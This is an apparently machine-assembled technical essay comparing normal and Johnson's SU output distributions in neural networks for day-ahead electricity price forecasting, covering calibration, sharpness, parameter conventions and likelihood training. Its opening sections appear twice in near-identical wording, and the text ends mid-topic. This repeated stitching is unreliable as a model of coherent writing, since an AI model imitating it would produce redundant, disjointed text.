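# Normal and Johnson's SU output distributions in neural network forecasting: effects on calibration and sharpness

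## What a probabilistic forecast is and how a neural network produces one

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability distribution to a quantity not yet known, such as tomorrow's temperature or electricity price. One of the simplest ways to produce one with a neural network is to choose a family of distributions and train the network to output the family's parameters for each case. The usual choice is the normal distribution, which has two parameters, a centre and a width. Johnson's SU distribution (JSU), introduced in 1949, has four, and the extra two allow it to be asymmetric and to put more probability on extreme values. The choice of family affects both how reliable the forecast probabilities are and how narrow the forecasts can be.

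A point forecast of the German electricity price for delivery tomorrow at 18:00 is a single number, say €120 per megawatt-hour. A probabilistic forecast of the same price might have a 5% quantile of €90, a median of €120 and a 95% quantile of €190 (these figures are invented but typical). A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated probability of falling below, so this forecast gives a 5% chance of a price under €90, a 50% chance of one under €120, and a 5% chance of one above €190. These three quantiles are points on a curve, the predictive distribution. Its distribution function F gives, for every price y, the probability F(y) that the outcome will be y or less, and the quantile at level p is the value q for which F(q) = p.

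The range from €90 to €190 is a 90% prediction interval, which leaves out 5% of the probability at each end. Its upper end is €70 above the median and its lower end only €30 below, an asymmetry that a point forecast cannot express. Traders need this kind of information. For example, Value-at-Risk, a standard measure of how much a portfolio might lose, is a quantile forecast, as Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting*.

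### Calibration and sharpness

If tomorrow's price is €200, the forecast above was not necessarily wrong, because one outcome in ten should fall outside a 90% interval. Only a long run of forecasts and outcomes can show whether the probabilities were right. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a method as calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen with relative frequency p. For intervals, the measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside. Over a year of 90% intervals, coverage should be close to 90%.

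Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, usually measured by the width of the prediction intervals. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, stress that calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, whereas sharpness is a property of the forecasts only. An analyst can therefore measure sharpness before any of the prices are known.

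A small simulation in the same paper shows why calibration is not enough. At each step, the computer draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster sees μ and forecasts the second distribution. Another ignores μ and always forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the correct long-run distribution of the outcomes. Over 10,000 rounds, the informed forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes and the uninformed forecaster's covered 90.7%, so both are calibrated on this test. But the informed forecaster's intervals were narrower, at 3.29 units wide compared with 4.65. Similarly, someone who forecast each day's 18:00 electricity price with the distribution of all past 18:00 prices would be calibrated as long as the market did not change, but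 the forecasts would be of very little use to a trader.

Sharpness without calibration is worse, since anybody can issue narrow intervals. Gneiting and his co-authors therefore put calibration first and say that a forecaster should make predictive distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. They conjectured that this aim is equivalent to seeking the true distribution, or at least that no sufficiently calibrated forecaster can be sharper than one who knows the true distribution. They proved such a result only for forecasters who issue the same distribution every time. They also constructed cases in which a forecaster meets one common definition of calibration but is, on average, sharper than the true distribution. The aim is therefore a good working rule rather than a theorem, and what it requires depends on how strictly one checks calibration.

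### From a number to a distribution

A feed-forward neural network passes its inputs, such as recent prices and tomorrow's expected demand, in one direction through hidden layers of units to an output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. If h is the list of numbers leaving one layer, the next hidden layer computes a(hW + b), where W holds the weights, b holds the constants, and a is the activation function. In a point-forecasting network, the output is a weighted sum without the nonlinear step. Training adjusts all the weights until the outputs are close to the prices in past data, measured for example by squared or absolute error.

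To make this network distributional, the modeller has the last layer output the parameters of a distribution instead of the price itself. *Electricity Price Forecasting* (Jędrzejewski, Lago and colleagues, 2022) describes this conversion for a network that forecasts the 24 hourly prices of the next day. A normal distribution needs a mean and a standard deviation for each hour, so the 24 outputs become 48. JSU has four parameters, so it needs 96. The inputs and hidden layers can stay the same, but the training objective has to change because the data contain only the price for each hour, not the standard deviation of its distribution. The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the weights so that the forecast distributions give high probability density to the prices that occurred.

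*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) explains that a network trained to minimise squared error learns the conditional mean, which is the average outcome for the given inputs. The squared error that remains after training gives a single variance for all inputs. The mean and variance together define a normal predictive distribution whose centre changes with the inputs but whose width stays the same. An electricity forecaster using this distribution would attach the same error bar to a mild Sunday in May and a windless evening in January.

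Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, let the width of the forecast distribution vary with the input. They gave the network a second output unit for the variance, with an exponential function to keep it positive, and trained both outputs by maximizing the likelihood. On artificial data with normal noise of varying size, 67.0% of the errors on new points fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact normal distribution. On measurements of a laser's intensity, where they knew the errors were not normal, the shares on new points were lower, at 63.1% and 88.0%.

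The wrong distribution family may explain part of this miscalibration, and Nix and Weigend connect the distortion with the non-normal errors. I think overfitting probably contributed too. On the training points the shares were 69.4% and 94.9%, close to normal, while the squared error was about ten times larger on the new points. A network that fits its training data too closely will issue error bars that are too narrow, whatever family it uses.

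## What a probabilistic forecast is and how a neural network produces one

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability distribution to a quantity that is not yet known, such as tomorrow's temperature or the demand for electricity or its price. One of the simplest ways to produce one with a neural network is to choose a family of distributions in advance and train the network to output the family's parameters for each case. The usual choice is the normal distribution, which has two parameters, a centre and a width. Johnson's SU distribution (JSU) has four, and the extra two let the distribution lean to one side and put more probability on extreme values. The choice of family affects both how reliable the stated probabilities are and how narrow the forecasts can be.

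A point forecast of the German electricity price for delivery tomorrow at 18:00 is a single number, say €120 per megawatt-hour. A probabilistic forecast for the same hour might have a 5% quantile of €90, a median of €120 and a 95% quantile of €190 (invented but realistic figures). A quantile is a value with a stated probability below it, so this forecast gives a 5% chance of a price under €90, an even chance of one under €120, and a 5% chance of one above €190. These quantiles are three points on a curve that describes the full predictive distribution. The curve is the distribution function F, which gives, for every price y, the probability F(y) that the outcome will be y or less. The quantile at level p is the value q for which F(q) = p.

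The range from €90 to €190 is a 90% prediction interval, which leaves out 5% of the probability at each end. Its upper end is €70 above the median and its lower end only €30 below, an asymmetry that a point forecast cannot show. Traders need this kind of information. Value-at-Risk, a standard measure of how much a portfolio might lose, is a quantile forecast, as Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting*.

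### Calibration and sharpness

If tomorrow's price is €200, the forecast above was not necessarily wrong, because one outcome in ten should fall outside a 90% interval. Only a long run of forecasts and outcomes can show whether the probabilities were right. In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004) call a method calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen with relative frequency p. For intervals, this means checking coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside, which should be close to 90% over a year of 90% intervals.

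Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, usually measured by the width of the prediction intervals. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, stress that sharpness is a property of the forecasts only, unlike calibration, which is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes. An analyst can therefore measure sharpness before any prices are known.

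A small simulation in the same paper shows why calibration is not enough. In each round, the computer draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An informed forecaster sees μ and issues the second distribution as the forecast. An uninformed forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the correct long-run distribution of the outcomes. Over 10,000 rounds, the informed forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes and the uninformed forecaster's covered 90.7%, so both are calibrated on this test. But the informed forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide, compared with 4.65 for the uninformed forecaster. Similarly, someone could forecast each day's 18:00 electricity price by issuing the distribution of all past 18:00 prices.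 These forecasts would be calibrated as long as the market did not change, but they would be of very little use to a trader.

Sharpness without calibration is worse than calibration without sharpness, since anyone can issue narrow intervals. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making predictive distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. They conjectured that this aim is equivalent to seeking the true distribution, or at least that no sufficiently calibrated forecaster can be sharper than one who knows the true distribution. They proved such a result only for forecasters who issue the same distribution every time. They also constructed cases in which a forecaster meets one common definition of calibration yet is sharper on average than the true distribution. The aim is therefore a good working rule rather than a theorem, and how much it requires depends on how strictly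 one checks calibration.

### From a number to a distribution

A feed-forward neural network passes its inputs, here data such as recent prices and tomorrow's expected demand, in one direction through hidden layers of units to an output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. If h is the list of numbers leaving one layer, the next hidden layer computes a(hW + b), where W holds the weights, b holds the constants and a is the activation function. In a point-forecasting network, the output is usually a weighted sum with no activation function applied. Training adjusts all the weights until the outputs are close to the prices in past data, measured for example by squared or absolute error.

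To make this network distributional, the modeller uses the last layer's weighted sums to supply the parameters of a distribution instead of the price itself. *Electricity Price Forecasting* (Jędrzejewski, Lago and colleagues, 2022) describes this change for a network that forecasts the next day's 24 hourly prices. A normal distribution needs a mean and a standard deviation for each hour, so the network has 48 outputs instead of 24. JSU needs four parameters for each hour, which makes 96 outputs. The inputs and hidden layers can stay the same, but the training target has to change because the data contain only the prices, not their "true" standard deviations. The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the weights so that the forecast distributions give high probability density to the prices that occurred.

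Ordinary neural network training already implies a simple probabilistic forecast. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, explained that a network trained to minimise squared error learns the conditional mean, which is the average outcome for the given inputs. The remaining squared error provides a single overall variance. Together, the mean and variance define a normal predictive distribution whose centre changes with the inputs but whose width stays fixed. An electricity forecaster using this distribution would attach the same error bar to a mild Sunday in May and a windless evening in January.

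In *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, Nix and Weigend let the width of the predicted distribution vary with the input. They gave the network a second output unit for the variance, with an exponential function to keep it positive, and trained both outputs by likelihood. On artificial data with normal noise of varying size, 67.0% of the errors on new points fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact normal distribution. On new points from measurements of a laser's intensity, where they knew the errors were not normal, the shares dropped to 63.1% and 88.0%.

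Nix and Weigend connect the distorted calibration in the laser result with the non-normal errors, but overfitting probably contributed too. On the training points the shares were 69.4% and 94.9%, close to those of a normal distribution, and the squared error was about ten times larger on the new points than on the training points. A network that fits its training data too closely will produce error bars that are too narrow, whichever distribution family it uses.

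Their method works with any single-peaked family of distributions, but it needs one more output unit for each further feature of the distribution that the network is to control. A JSU network uses the same method with two more units than a normal network. To allow for other shapes, Bishop's network instead outputs the weights, centres and widths of several normal distributions, and the forecast is their weighted sum. With enough components, such a mixture can approximate any density, but each component needs three outputs per price, so even three components need nine outputs, compared with four for JSU.

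Williams (1995), in *Using Neural Networks to Model Conditional Multivariate Densities*, extended the normal case to several quantities at once, including the correlations between them. The network then needs n(n + 3)/2 outputs for n quantities, or 324 for 24 hourly prices. The 48-output network needs fewer because it produces 24 separate distributions, but they don't show whether a high price at 18:00 tends to come with a high one at 19:00.

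Much later, Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), three researchers at Amazon, brought the approach to large-scale forecasting in *DeepAR*. They trained a single recurrent network, which carries information forward from each time step to the next, on many related series, such as the sales of different products. The network outputs all the parameters of a normal distribution for real-valued data, or of a negative binomial distribution for counts. They advise choosing a family that matches the statistical properties of the data, and require only that samples be quick to draw and that the logarithm of the density and its gradients be computable. JSU meets both conditions because it is a transformed normal distribution.

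Marcjasz and colleagues found only a handful of earlier uses of the method in energy forecasting, all with mixtures of normal distributions on top of more elaborate networks. They used a plain feed-forward network with two hidden layers and ran it once with normal outputs and once with JSU outputs, which makes their study the most direct comparison of the two families.

### The day-ahead auction

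The prices in that comparison come from the day-ahead market, the main marketplace for electricity in Europe. An auction around noon each day sets the prices for the whole of the next day. In the years most studies cover, each of the 24 hours had one price for all buyers and sellers. A forecaster has to finish by about 11:30, before the auction, so the forecast for 18:00 the next day is made about thirty hours ahead. By then the forecaster knows past prices, recent fuel prices, and the official predictions of the next day's demand and wind and solar output. Since this information is the same for all 24 hours, one network can forecast them together.

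Europe's national auctions run through a shared mechanism, the Single Day-Ahead Coupling, which moved to quarter-hourly prices for delivery from 1 October 2025 (SDAC, 2025). A day now has 96 prices, so a network that forecasts each of them would need 192 outputs with normal distributions and 384 with JSU.

German electricity prices show the range of values the distributions have to cover. The average for 2025 was €89.32 per megawatt-hour, according to *Record high for solar generation in each quarter* (2026), a review from SMARD, the German energy regulator's data platform. The highest price was €583.40, for the hour from 17:00 to 18:00 on 20 January, when forecasters expected demand of 69.7 gigawatt-hours and only about 3.4 gigawatt-hours of wind and solar generation. The lowest was −€250.32. Prices fall below zero when a lot of inflexible generation meets low demand, typically on summer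 weekends and public holidays. In 2025, prices were negative in 573 of the 8,760 hours and above €300 in only 40.

The price range has widened in 2026. In the second quarter, prices ran from −€500.00 to €747.10, according to SMARD's *Slight increase in generation and consumption*. On 3 December, a *Dunkelflaute*, a spell with little sun or wind, pushed the price to a peak of €994.19 and the day's average to €558.05, the highest since autumn 2022 (Enkhardt, *Dunkelflaute lässt Strompreis auf Höchstwert von 994,19 Euro pro Megawattstunde steigen*, 2026).

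A normal distribution does not fit such data well. Because it is symmetric, a network that puts the median at €120 and the 95% quantile at €190 must put the 5% quantile at €50, although it was €90 in the opening example. The shape of its tails is also fixed, so the 99% quantile must be about €219, regardless of how often prices actually go higher. The network can shift and stretch the curve from hour to hour but cannot change its shape. Marcjasz and colleagues plotted German prices from 2015 to 2018 for selected hours and saw heavy tails and skew that the normal curve missed, and JSU appeared to fit better.

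That does not settle the matter, for two reasons. First, more parameters make a model harder to fit to a given amount of data, as Jędrzejewski and colleagues warn, and a badly estimated skew could make the forecast worse than no skew at all. Second, a histogram pools prices from calm and tense days, whereas the network issues a separate distribution for each day. Suppose that each day's price followed a normal distribution, narrow on calm days and wide on tense ones. The pooled prices would still have heavy tails, and they would also be skewed if the tense days were the expensive ones. A normal network that got each day's centre and width right would then not need JSU. The choice of distribution should depend on the shape of the uncertainty that remains once the network has used its inputs, and a histogram of raw prices cannot show that.

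## The normal and Johnson's SU distributions

How far a JSU network can vary the shape of its forecasts from hour to hour follows from the formulas of the two families.

### The normal distribution

A normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ has the distribution function F(x) = Φ((x − μ)/σ), where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The quantile of F at level p is μ + σz, where z is the standard normal quantile at the same level, for instance 1.645 when p = 0.95.

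The central 90% interval of a normal distribution runs from μ − 1.645σ to μ + 1.645σ, so it is 3.29σ wide. The 50% interval is 1.35σ wide and the 99% interval is 5.15σ wide. Because these multiples are fixed, a network that widens the 99% interval to allow for price spikes also widens the 50% interval in the same proportion.

### Johnson's transformation

Johnson (1949), in *Systems of Frequency Curves Generated by Methods of Translation*, built new distributions out of the normal one. The method is to pick a function that turns the variable of interest, x, into a standard normal variable z. Each choice of function produces a different family, and the function for the SU family (the U stands for "unbounded") is

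z = γ + δ asinh((x − ξ)/λ), with δ and λ positive.

Here asinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine, asinh(y) = ln(y + √(y² + 1)). It undoes the hyperbolic sine, sinh(u) = (eᵘ − e⁻ᵘ)/2, so solving for x gives a recipe for producing JSU values from standard normal ones:

X = ξ + λ sinh((Z − γ)/δ).

The other formulas follow from this line. Since sinh is increasing, X is at most x exactly when Z is at most γ + δ asinh((x − ξ)/λ), which gives the distribution function. Replacing Z with a normal quantile gives the JSU quantile, and differentiating the distribution function gives the density. The mean follows from the average of e^(Z/δ), which is exp(1/(2δ²)). In the table, y is (x − ξ)/λ, ω is exp(1/δ²), and cosh(u) is (eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ)/2.

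| | Normal | JSU |
|---|---|---|
| Density at x | exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)) | δ exp(−(γ + δ asinh y)²/2) / (λ√(2π)√(1 + y²)) |
| Distribution function | Φ((x − μ)/σ) | Φ(γ + δ asinh y) |
| Quantile at level p | μ + σz | ξ + λ sinh((z − γ)/δ) |
| Median | μ | ξ − λ sinh(γ/δ) |
| Mean | μ | ξ − λ√ω sinh(γ/δ) |
| Variance | σ² | (λ²/2)(ω − 1)(ω cosh(2γ/δ) + 1) |

### What the four parameters do

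Changing ξ shifts the whole distribution, and changing λ stretches it around ξ. The other two parameters, γ and δ, set the shape through sinh, which is almost a straight line near zero but grows exponentially in magnitude further out. When γ = 0, the middle of the normal distribution falls on the straight part and the tails fall on the steep parts, so the transformation stretches both tails equally. The smaller δ is, the more of the distribution reaches the steep parts and the heavier the tails become. A negative γ moves the middle to the right of zero, so the transformation stretches values above the median more than values below it and the right tail is longer. A positive γ makes the left tail longer.

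The quantile formula makes this exact. Take a central interval whose ends are the normal quantiles −z and z. Its width under a JSU is

2λ cosh(γ/δ) sinh(z/δ).

Only the last factor depends on the level of the interval, so δ alone determines the ratio of the 99% interval's width to the 50% interval's width. This ratio is 3.8 for a normal distribution and 5.8 for a JSU with δ = 1.5, whatever its skew.

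One measure of the interval's asymmetry is the part above the median minus the part below, divided by the full width. For the JSU this equals −tanh(γ/δ) tanh(z/(2δ)), where tanh is sinh/cosh and always lies between −1 and 1. The size of the asymmetry therefore cannot exceed tanh(z/(2δ)), however extreme γ is. This limit shrinks as δ grows, so a JSU can be strongly skewed only if δ is small, which also makes its tails heavy.

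This limit already matters for the opening forecast for 18:00, which has a 5% quantile of €90, a median of €120 and a 95% quantile of €190. Its asymmetry is (70 − 30)/100 = 0.4, and no JSU with δ above about 1.94 can match it. With δ = 1.5, the parameters ξ = 89.9, λ = 22.5 and γ = −1.65 reproduce all three quantiles. The location ξ is then €30 below the median, so it is not a useful measure of the forecast's centre.

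Three quantiles do not determine four parameters, however. A JSU with δ = 1, ξ = 108.1, λ = 16.2 and γ = −0.68 fits the same three values. Its 99% quantile is €271, compared with €249 for δ = 1.5 and €219 for the normal distribution with the same median and 95% quantile. *Asymmetric Errors* (2024) makes a similar point about measurements, where four parameters are one too many for a central value with two unequal error bars. In a price forecast, the extra parameter describes the far tail, and a network has to estimate it from the rare hours with such extreme prices.

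### The normal distribution as a limit

For small u, sinh(u) is approximately u + u³/6. Setting γ = 0 and λ = δσ in the transformation therefore gives

X ≈ ξ + σ(Z + Z³/(6δ²)).

As δ grows, the cubic term vanishes, leaving ξ + σZ, a normal variable with mean ξ and standard deviation σ. The approximation is close at δ = 10, where the cubic term changes the distance from the mean by only 1.5% for a value three standard deviations away. A moderate skew does not prevent this convergence if γ/δ stays fixed as δ grows.

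The scale λ also has to grow, because if δ rises while λ stays fixed, the distribution shrinks towards a single point instead of keeping its width. A JSU network trained on data with normal errors would therefore have to increase δ and λ together. It would approach the normal distribution without ever reaching it, though in practice the remaining difference is too small to matter.

If γ goes to minus infinity while δ stays fixed, one of the two exponentials in sinh becomes negligible. The SU distribution, suitably rescaled, then also has a lognormal limit, meaning that the logarithm of the variable is normal. Johnson used the lognormal family as the boundary between the SU family and a bounded counterpart, SB.

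### Equal variance, unequal sharpness

A fair comparison of the two shapes needs distributions with the same mean and variance, here 0 and 1. Setting ξ = γ = 0 gives a mean of 0 and no skew, and reduces the variance formula to λ²(ω² − 1)/2. For δ = 1.5, ω is 1.560 and the variance is 0.716λ², so λ must be 1.18 for the variance to be 1.

Kurtosis, the usual summary of tail weight, is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is 3 for every normal distribution, and excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3. For a symmetric JSU, the excess kurtosis is (ω⁴ + 2ω² − 3)/2, which is 3.89 at δ = 1.5. The table gives the excess kurtosis and central interval widths for the normal distribution and three symmetric JSU distributions, all with variance 1.

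| Distribution | λ | Excess kurtosis | 50% width | 90% width | 99% width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | 0 | 1.35 | 3.29 | 5.15 |
| JSU, δ = 3 | 2.83 | 0.53 | 1.29 | 3.27 | 5.49 |
| JSU, δ = 1.5 | 1.18 | 3.89 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 6.37 |
| JSU, δ = 1 | 0.56 | 33.2 | 0.81 | 2.79 | 7.31 |

When the two distributions have the same standard deviation and δ = 1.5, the JSU's 50% interval is 19% narrower than the normal's, its 90% interval is 4% narrower and its 99% interval is 24% wider. The widths are equal at a level of about 93%. The JSU forecast is therefore sharper when measured by 90% intervals but less sharp when measured by 99% intervals, so comparing sharpness between families requires several levels.

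A heavy-tailed Johnson's SU distribution has a narrower 90% interval than a normal distribution with the same variance. A few very large deviations account for much of its variance, so the rest of the distribution must be closer to the centre. The 90% interval is a poor indicator of heavy tails, though, because the two widths are almost the same even when the shapes are quite different.

The two distributions diverge quickly further from the mean. Under the normal distribution, a value falls more than five standard deviations from the mean about once in 1.7 million cases, or once in 200 years of hourly prices. Under the JSU with δ = 1.5, this happens about once in 800 cases, or eleven hours a year. If prices followed this JSU, a normal forecast with the correct variance would be too wide in the middle and far too narrow at the extremes.

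### Why the mean is unstable

The median of a JSU is ξ − λ sinh(γ/δ), and the mean is √ω = exp(1/(2δ²)) times as far from ξ in the same direction. For δ = 1.5 this factor is 1.25, which puts the mean in the 18:00 example at €127.50, a reasonable distance above the median of €120. But the factor grows as δ falls, reaching 1.65 at δ = 1, 7.4 at δ = 0.5 and 259 at δ = 0.3.

Suppose a network outputs ξ = 100, λ = 10 and γ = −0.1, which gives a slight skew to the right. With δ = 0.5, the median is about €102 and the mean is about €115. If δ falls to 0.3, the median rises to about €103 and the mean to about €978. A modest error in δ can therefore make the mean useless as a price forecast while barely changing the median.

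The median can also shift when δ shrinks, because sinh(γ/δ) grows if γ does not shrink too. But this term grows roughly like the exponential of 1/δ, whereas the extra factor in the mean grows like the exponential of 1/δ². If γ and δ shrink in proportion, the median does not change.

This happens because the mean involves an average of e^(Z/δ), half of which comes from values of Z above 1/δ. For δ = 0.3, these are values above 3.33, which occur about once in 2,300 draws. Four years of training data contain fewer than 1,500 prices for any given hour of the day, so the mean would depend heavily on a part of the tail with perhaps one training example.

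This matters when someone needs a single number from the forecast. Marcjasz and colleagues calculated mean absolute error from the median and root mean squared error from the mean. When combined by quantile averaging, their JSU forecasts had a lower mean absolute error than the normal ones (3.56 against 3.67) but a higher root mean squared error (6.17 against 5.96). The fragile mean is a plausible reason for the higher squared error, but the study did not isolate its effect. Another possible reason is that training a normal network by likelihood is close to minimising squared error, which would favour it on that measure.

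Forecasters can protect against extreme JSU means in two simple ways. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) uses the median of the JSU distribution as its point forecast. Brusaferri, Ballarino and colleagues (2024), in *On-line conformalized neural networks ensembles for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, transform the network's output to keep δ above 1, so the mean is at most 1.65 times as far from ξ as the median.

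### Two parameterisations

Lipiecki and Weron use Johnson's original parameters (ξ, λ, γ, δ). Much of the statistical literature instead uses the parameters μ, σ, ν and τ from GAMLSS (generalised additive models for location, scale and shape), a regression framework in which every parameter of a distribution can depend on the inputs. In this version, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the JSU itself. *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting* (Ciarreta, Muniain and Zarraga, 2026) applies GAMLSS to Spanish prices.

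To convert from the GAMLSS form to the original one, set δ = τ and γ = −ν, and calculate ω from τ as before. Then compute

c = [½(ω − 1)(ω cosh(2ν/τ) + 1)]^(−1/2),

which is the scale that would give a variance of 1. The original scale is λ = cσ, and the original location is ξ = μ − cσ√ω sinh(ν/τ). The 18:00 forecast with ξ = 89.9, λ = 22.5, γ = −1.65 and δ = 1.5 becomes μ = 127.5, σ = 34.0, ν = 1.65 and τ = 1.5. These numbers are easier to read, since they describe a price of about €127 give or take €34, with a long right tail.

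The skew parameter has opposite signs in the two forms, which is easy to get wrong because their names and symbols overlap. In the R package gamlss.dist, *The Johnson's Su distribution for fitting a GAMLSS* defines the function JSU, in which a positive ν means positive skew. *The original Johnson's Su distribution for fitting a GAMLSS*, from the same package, defines JSUo, which uses the same four Greek letters but keeps Johnson's original sign, so a positive ν means negative skew. TensorFlow Probability, a library that many distributional networks use, also follows the original form. According to tfprobability's *Johnson's SU-distribution*, the manual page for its R version, the parameter named "skewness" is Johnson's γ, so a positive "skewness" gives negative skew. SciPy's *Johnson SU Distribution* calls the shape parameters a and b, which avoids the misleading name.

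| Source | Location | Scale | Skew | Tail weight | A positive skew parameter gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson; Lipiecki and Weron | ξ | λ | γ | δ | a long left tail |
| Brusaferri and colleagues | λ | σ | ζ | τ | a long left tail |
| SciPy | loc | scale | a | b | a long left tail |
| tfprobability | loc | scale | skewness | tailweight | a long left tail |
| gamlss.dist, JSUo | μ | σ | ν | τ | a long left tail |
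| gamlss.dist, JSU; Ciarreta and colleagues | μ (mean) | σ (standard deviation) | ν | τ | a long right tail |

A study's published symbols may not show which form it used. Marcjasz and colleagues write μ, σ, ν and τ and call the first two location and scale. Lipiecki and Weron describe this as the moment-based form, but the same letters would fit JSUo, and the networks ran in TensorFlow. It is safer to check the code before reusing fitted parameters.

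The manual page for gamlss.dist's JSU states that the distribution approaches the normal as τ goes to 0, but the formula on the same page gives the normal for large τ. Ciarreta and colleagues state the limit correctly, as does *Simulation-based Forecasting for Intraday Power Markets* (2022).

Lipiecki and Weron chose the original form because it gives quantiles analytically. This is more a convenience than a real difference between the forms, since the GAMLSS form also has an explicit quantile function, μ + cσ[sinh((z + ν)/τ) − √ω sinh(ν/τ)], which the package implements in *R/JSU.R*.

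The GAMLSS form is also unstable at small δ. It holds the mean and standard deviation fixed, so the exponential terms narrow the middle of the distribution instead. With no skew and τ = 0.5, the 50% interval is 0.09σ wide, compared with 1.35σ for a normal distribution. A network can therefore output a sensible mean and standard deviation while its central intervals are far too narrow.

### Shapes the JSU cannot take

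Every JSU has a single peak. The slope of the log density is zero at a peak, so for the JSU y/√(1 + y²) must equal −δ(γ + δ asinh y) there. As y increases, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they meet exactly once. A forecaster may believe that tomorrow's price will be near either €20 or €150, depending on whether a storm front arrives before the evening. A JSU can cover both values only by also giving substantial probability to the prices in between, whereas a mixture of two normal distributions can give those prices very little.

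A JSU also cannot have thinner tails than a normal distribution. Jones and Pewsey (2009), in *Sinh-arcsinh distributions*, note that all symmetric members of the family have heavier tails than the normal, and they propose a related four-parameter family that also allows lighter tails. In skewed members, one side may be short near the centre, as in the 18:00 example, but far enough out the density on both sides still falls more slowly than any normal density. If the errors that remain after the network has used its inputs are lighter-tailed than normal, the JSU can at best approximate a normal distribution.

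Finally, the JSU covers the whole real line, as the normal does, while auction prices have limits. Ciarreta and colleagues report that Spain moved its floor from €0 to −€500 per megawatt-hour in July 2021 to match the European limits, and that its ceiling has been €4,000 since May 2022. Both families give some probability to prices beyond such limits, though on most days it is negligible. The limits matter more when the price is likely to land exactly on one, as the German price did at −€500.00 in the second quarter of 2026, because a continuous density cannot give a single value positive probability. Spanish forecasters had this problem more often before 2021, when prices could not fall below zero.

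## Building and training the network

Marcjasz and colleagues, like Brusaferri and colleagues, use networks with two hidden layers followed by a parameter layer. The normal and JSU versions differ only in the parameter layer and the loss.

### From inputs to valid parameters

Marcjasz and colleagues used an automatic search to choose each network's inputs from 14 groups, which contain 227 numbers in total. The groups are the 24 hourly prices from one, two, three and seven days before delivery, three days of load forecasts, two days of wind and solar forecasts, the latest prices of coal, gas, oil and emission allowances, and the day of the week. Brusaferri and colleagues kept only the groups that that search had always selected, which contain 123 numbers. They also standardised the data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

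The second hidden layer feeds the parameter layer, which computes 48 weighted sums in a normal network and 96 in a JSU network. Marcjasz's 2023 doctoral thesis describes this layer as a set of sub-layers, one for each distribution parameter. The arithmetic is the same as in one wide layer, but the split lets the modeller penalise the weights for each parameter separately.

The JSU network's extra outputs add little to its size. For Germany, Brusaferri and colleagues chose 896 units per hidden layer for both distributions. The normal network then has about 958,000 weights and biases, and the JSU network has about 1,001,000, or 4.5% more.

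A weighted sum can take any value, but a scale or tail weight must be positive. Brusaferri and colleagues therefore transform the four raw outputs for each hour, o₁ to o₄, as follows:

ξ = o₁

λ = 0.001 + 3 softplus(o₂)

δ = 1 + 3 softplus(o₃)

γ = o₄

The softplus function, softplus(o) = ln(1 + eᵒ), is always positive. It is close to zero for very negative inputs and nearly linear for large positive ones. The exponential that Nix and Weigend used is also positive, but raising its input by 1 multiplies the result by about 2.7, so a few extreme prices can inflate the scale quickly. *It Is Likely That Your Loss Should be a Likelihood* (2020) reports that the exponential caused instabilities and that softplus behaved better, especially when shifted. *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (2024) shifts softplus so that a raw output of zero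 gives a standard deviation of 1, which made training shorter and more stable.

With the transformations above, raw outputs of zero give λ = 2.08 and δ = 3.08, a nearly normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.71. An untrained network with small raw outputs therefore starts near this distribution, whose width suits standardised prices but would be far too narrow for prices in euros.

The floor of 1 on δ rules out the heaviest tails. By the width formula given earlier, the 99% interval can be at most 9.0 times as wide as the 50% interval, compared with 3.8 times for a normal distribution. The floor also limits skew, because the longer side of a 90% interval can be at most e^1.645, or 5.2, times the shorter side. The 18:00 forecast, with a ratio of 2.3, is well within that limit. The floor prevents the runaway means described in the previous section, but if the true tail weight in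 some hours were 0.7, the network could not represent it and its most extreme quantiles would probably be too close to the centre. Since δ has no upper limit, the forecasts can still approach a normal distribution.

### The likelihood and its gradients

Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the price that occurred. Leaving out a constant, the loss for one price y is

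normal: ln σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

For Johnson's SU distribution, the negative log-likelihood of an observation y is, up to an additive constant, ln λ − ln δ + ½ ln(1 + u²) + ½z², where u = (y − ξ)/λ and z = γ + δ asinh(u).

In both cases the first term is smaller for narrower forecasts, and the squared term grows as the price moves away from the centre. The JSU loss takes little computation because z has an explicit formula. *Tukey g-and-h neural network regression for non-Gaussian data* (2024) trains a network in the same way for another four-parameter transformation of the normal distribution, which generally has no explicit inverse. A distributional network can also minimise other scores, such as the CRPS, which the next section introduces.

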